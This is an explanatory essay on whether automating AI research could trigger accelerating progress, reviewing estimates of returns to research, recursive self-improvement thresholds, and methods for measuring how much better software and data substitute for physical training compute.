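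*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but calls the evidence on compute mixed. It leaves open whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves out limits on training and experiment compute.

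The AI Futures Model is a middle case, in which labour and experiment compute combine with an elasticity of substitution slightly below 1. It also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which raises the value of each experiment without using more chips. In Lifland's median case, research does not accelerate from improvements in taste alone, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings do get faster in 38% of his simulations. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires taste, and there is little evidence about that.

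### If chips are what matters

The main model in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, contrary to the optimists, that software progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour. This makes acceleration by software alone impossible. Software efficiency and time horizons both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

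They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, across about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it is not evidence that chips, rather than ideas, limit software research, because the models within each family use the same software. The forecast is most useful for showing what happens if the experiment bottleneck is severe.

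Under that assumption, physical compute also drives growth in the software multiplier. A forecaster who expects chip supply to slow but software to keep improving at its old rate would therefore overestimate effective compute. The same slowdown reduces growth in effective compute much less in Davidson and Houlden's model, because AI labour can keep improving software.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

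Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approached the question without estimating the elasticity. They asked how much a more capable model raises research output today, whatever the mix of labour and chips. Progress accelerates without more outside inputs if:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from software > 1

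They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. They estimated the last term from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. They assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

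They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from early 2025, when AI's benefit to productivity was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises total research output by a smaller factor. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

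Some direct evidence also suggests that extra AI labour has diminishing returns. METR had AI agents look for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding more.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year that includes post-training. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.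 The calculation also assumes that software gains are equally large at every scale of training. If some gains appear only in larger runs, better algorithms will eventually need more physical compute to make AI more capable.

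## How much physical compute is better software worth?

The yearly tripling of software efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assumed is an estimate, because nobody has measured the software multiplier directly. To do so, a developer would have to match a current frontier model using the reference software, which would take many times the compute of the frontier run. Forecasters instead compare the capabilities of published models from different dates, subtract the improvement that growth in training compute can explain, and count the rest as software progress. A forecaster who overestimates the effect of compute will therefore underestimate software progress. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

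### Fitting a formula to published models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the software stays the same, and b is the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes within one family isolates k, because they share the same algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed, a model's score and training compute determine its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

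Small errors in k cause large errors in the result. Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also estimated k from all models at once and got 0.22, which gives a yearly gain of only 2.7-fold. That k is probably too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so part of the software's effect is counted in k.

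An earlier fit has a similar problem. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that software quality differs between companies and may be correlated with how much compute they have. If the companies with the most compute also have the best software, the fit underestimates software progress because it attributes their whole lead to compute. It overestimates progress if companies with little compute make up for it with better software. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, wrote in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the true rate of software progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

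### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The alternative is to pick a narrow band of capability and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute is falling. This method doesn't assume a formula for how capability depends on compute, but few models qualify. Ho and colleagues accepted lines through as few as three models, and their estimates for ten bands ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold yearly reduction in required compute, with a median of about 10-fold.

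Comparing models released close together can give absurd estimates of annual software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The model with the least training compute at a given performance level can also be a distilled one, whose compute figure excludes the compute used to train its teacher model.

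Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and the average, using Scher's subjective weights, was about 60-fold. Scher expected a gain of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that some model already has, which can take much less compute than reaching it first.

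In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho's best guess is that better software, counting both pretraining and post-training, is worth a 10-fold increase in compute each year. One of his reasons is a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The later model scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

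| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly pretraining | Fitted formula | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
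| MIRI (2025) | Language models, 2023–2025, with some post-training | Lines through the cheapest models | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | All training of language models | Judgement | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The 2025 and 2026 estimates are higher than the two earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that software progress has sped up, because the newer estimates include some post-training and use different data and methods. The ranges matter more than this increase. Over five years, software gains of 2-fold a year would multiply effective compute by 32, and gains of 50-fold a year would multiply it by about 300 million. Physical compute growing fivefold a year would multiply it by about 3,000 over the same period. The uncertainty about software is therefore about 7 OOMs, twice the 3.5 OOMs that growth in physical compute adds.

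### Testing the changes one at a time

It is hard to see where such large gains could have come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar network designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so gains of 10-fold a year would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find the source of algorithmic progress. They changed one design choice at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They started with the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. They ended with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which compares tokens with one another directly.

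Together, the changes cut the required compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from the separate tests would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. The total was below 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found for 2012–2023.

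The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that some savings grow with the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, and found that in both designs the loss above an unavoidable minimum follows a power law:

loss above the minimum = constant × (training compute)^−α

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles its compute saving over an LSTM. The experiments show part of this trend. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

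Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the scale of notable training runs in 2023. At that scale the total saving is 3,360-fold, which comes from three sources:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saves 352-fold.
- A better balance between network size and training data saves 3.7-fold. An influential 2020 rule put too much of any extra compute into larger networks, and the Chinchilla scaling law corrected it in 2022.
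- Everything else saves 2.6-fold.

The new design and the better balance are both scale-dependent improvements. Measured in OOMs, they make up 88% of the total.

The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates across about 5 orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling up LSTMs than Transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is therefore only a rough guide, but the finding that two changes account for most of it is more robust, since it held in all of these variations.

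The estimated share that depends on scale could be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the saving grew with compute.

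### Progress compared with what?

If savings depend on scale, the rate of software progress depends on the reference software. Gundlach and colleagues demonstrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size. Training compute increases along the series at the historical rate of about fourfold a year.

The software multiplier of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The software does not improve at any point in the series. The 63% growth appears only because the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, made years earlier, helps larger runs more.

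The multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute can depend on the size of the training run, so a single number may not work for all runs. Relative to LSTMs, a 2023 run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has a multiplier of 3,360, while a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP with the same software has a multiplier of only about 20. A forecaster who applied the larger multiplier to the small run would overstate its effective compute by a factor of more than 100.

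### How much comes from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data. In September 2026, other researchers published an experiment that separates the effect of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict.

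At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 cut the required compute by a factor of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 44, but using the newest data and the newest recipe together reduced the required compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year.

These runs were about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, and the balance may be different at the frontier. A small network can learn only a little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one may do better with more text, even if much of it is poor, because strict filtering leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until unfiltered text worked best. Small runs also gain little from many changes to model recipes, because those changes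 are meant to keep very large runs stable. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text that companies pay experts to write.

Nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a rough check at small scale. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold more efficient use of the chips, a 5-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold gain from better data. Only the algorithms and data count towards the software multiplier, and together they give 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. This guess is close to the experiment's 1.57-fold, and both are well below the 3- to 10-fold estimates for larger models.

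Scale cannot explain the whole difference. Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, since a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution, but nobody has measured how much compute it saves at different scales.

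### What if training compute stopped growing?

Effective compute is a product, so better software always helps, however little compute there is. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which software can help only up to a limit set by compute. With A for software and T for training compute, the two formulas are:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. The units in this example are arbitrary:

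| Software (A) | Training compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With compute fixed at 10, improving software from 5 to 10 doubles capability under both formulas. Improving it from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold under the product formula. Under the other formula, capability stays at 100 because it is capped at the square of compute (T²), so raising it further requires more compute.

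When compute then rises from 10 to 100, capability under the second formula rises a hundredfold. A forecaster who believed the product formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that software had become ten times better, although nobody had changed it. This is the same error as inferring 63% yearly progress from a series of models with unchanging software.

Real software is less constrained by compute than in the extreme case, where tenfold more compute can raise the benefit of software tenfold. In the Gundlach experiments, the same increase roughly doubled the Transformer's advantage, and even small runs gained something from better software. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the product formula is wrong. That is reasonable for the switch to Transformers, where the advantage widens within the measured range, but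 too strong for the claim that most past progress depended on scale, which relies on extrapolating beyond that range.

The best reply to the compute limit is that researchers adapt to the compute they have. Compute grew several-fold a year throughout the period these estimates cover, so researchers had good reason to look for software that works well in ever larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would look for software that suits the sizes they could still run. The past record would then understate how much they could improve software without more compute.

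*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that some software improvements help even when compute is very scarce. One example is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The paper concludes that AI could keep improving under controls on hardware. But the known savings are modest. The scale-independent changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

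Anson Ho doubts that large savings of this kind are easy to find, because researchers would probably have found them already, but concedes that a very large number of automated researchers might succeed. Ho also thinks the limit may be weaker for better data, which affects whether software progress could accelerate without new chips.

Forethought adds that the level at which compute stops growing also matters. Software that works only in very large runs is hard to discover before anyone can afford such runs. If compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁷, researchers might find many improvements that nobody could test before, and software could improve faster than it has in the past.
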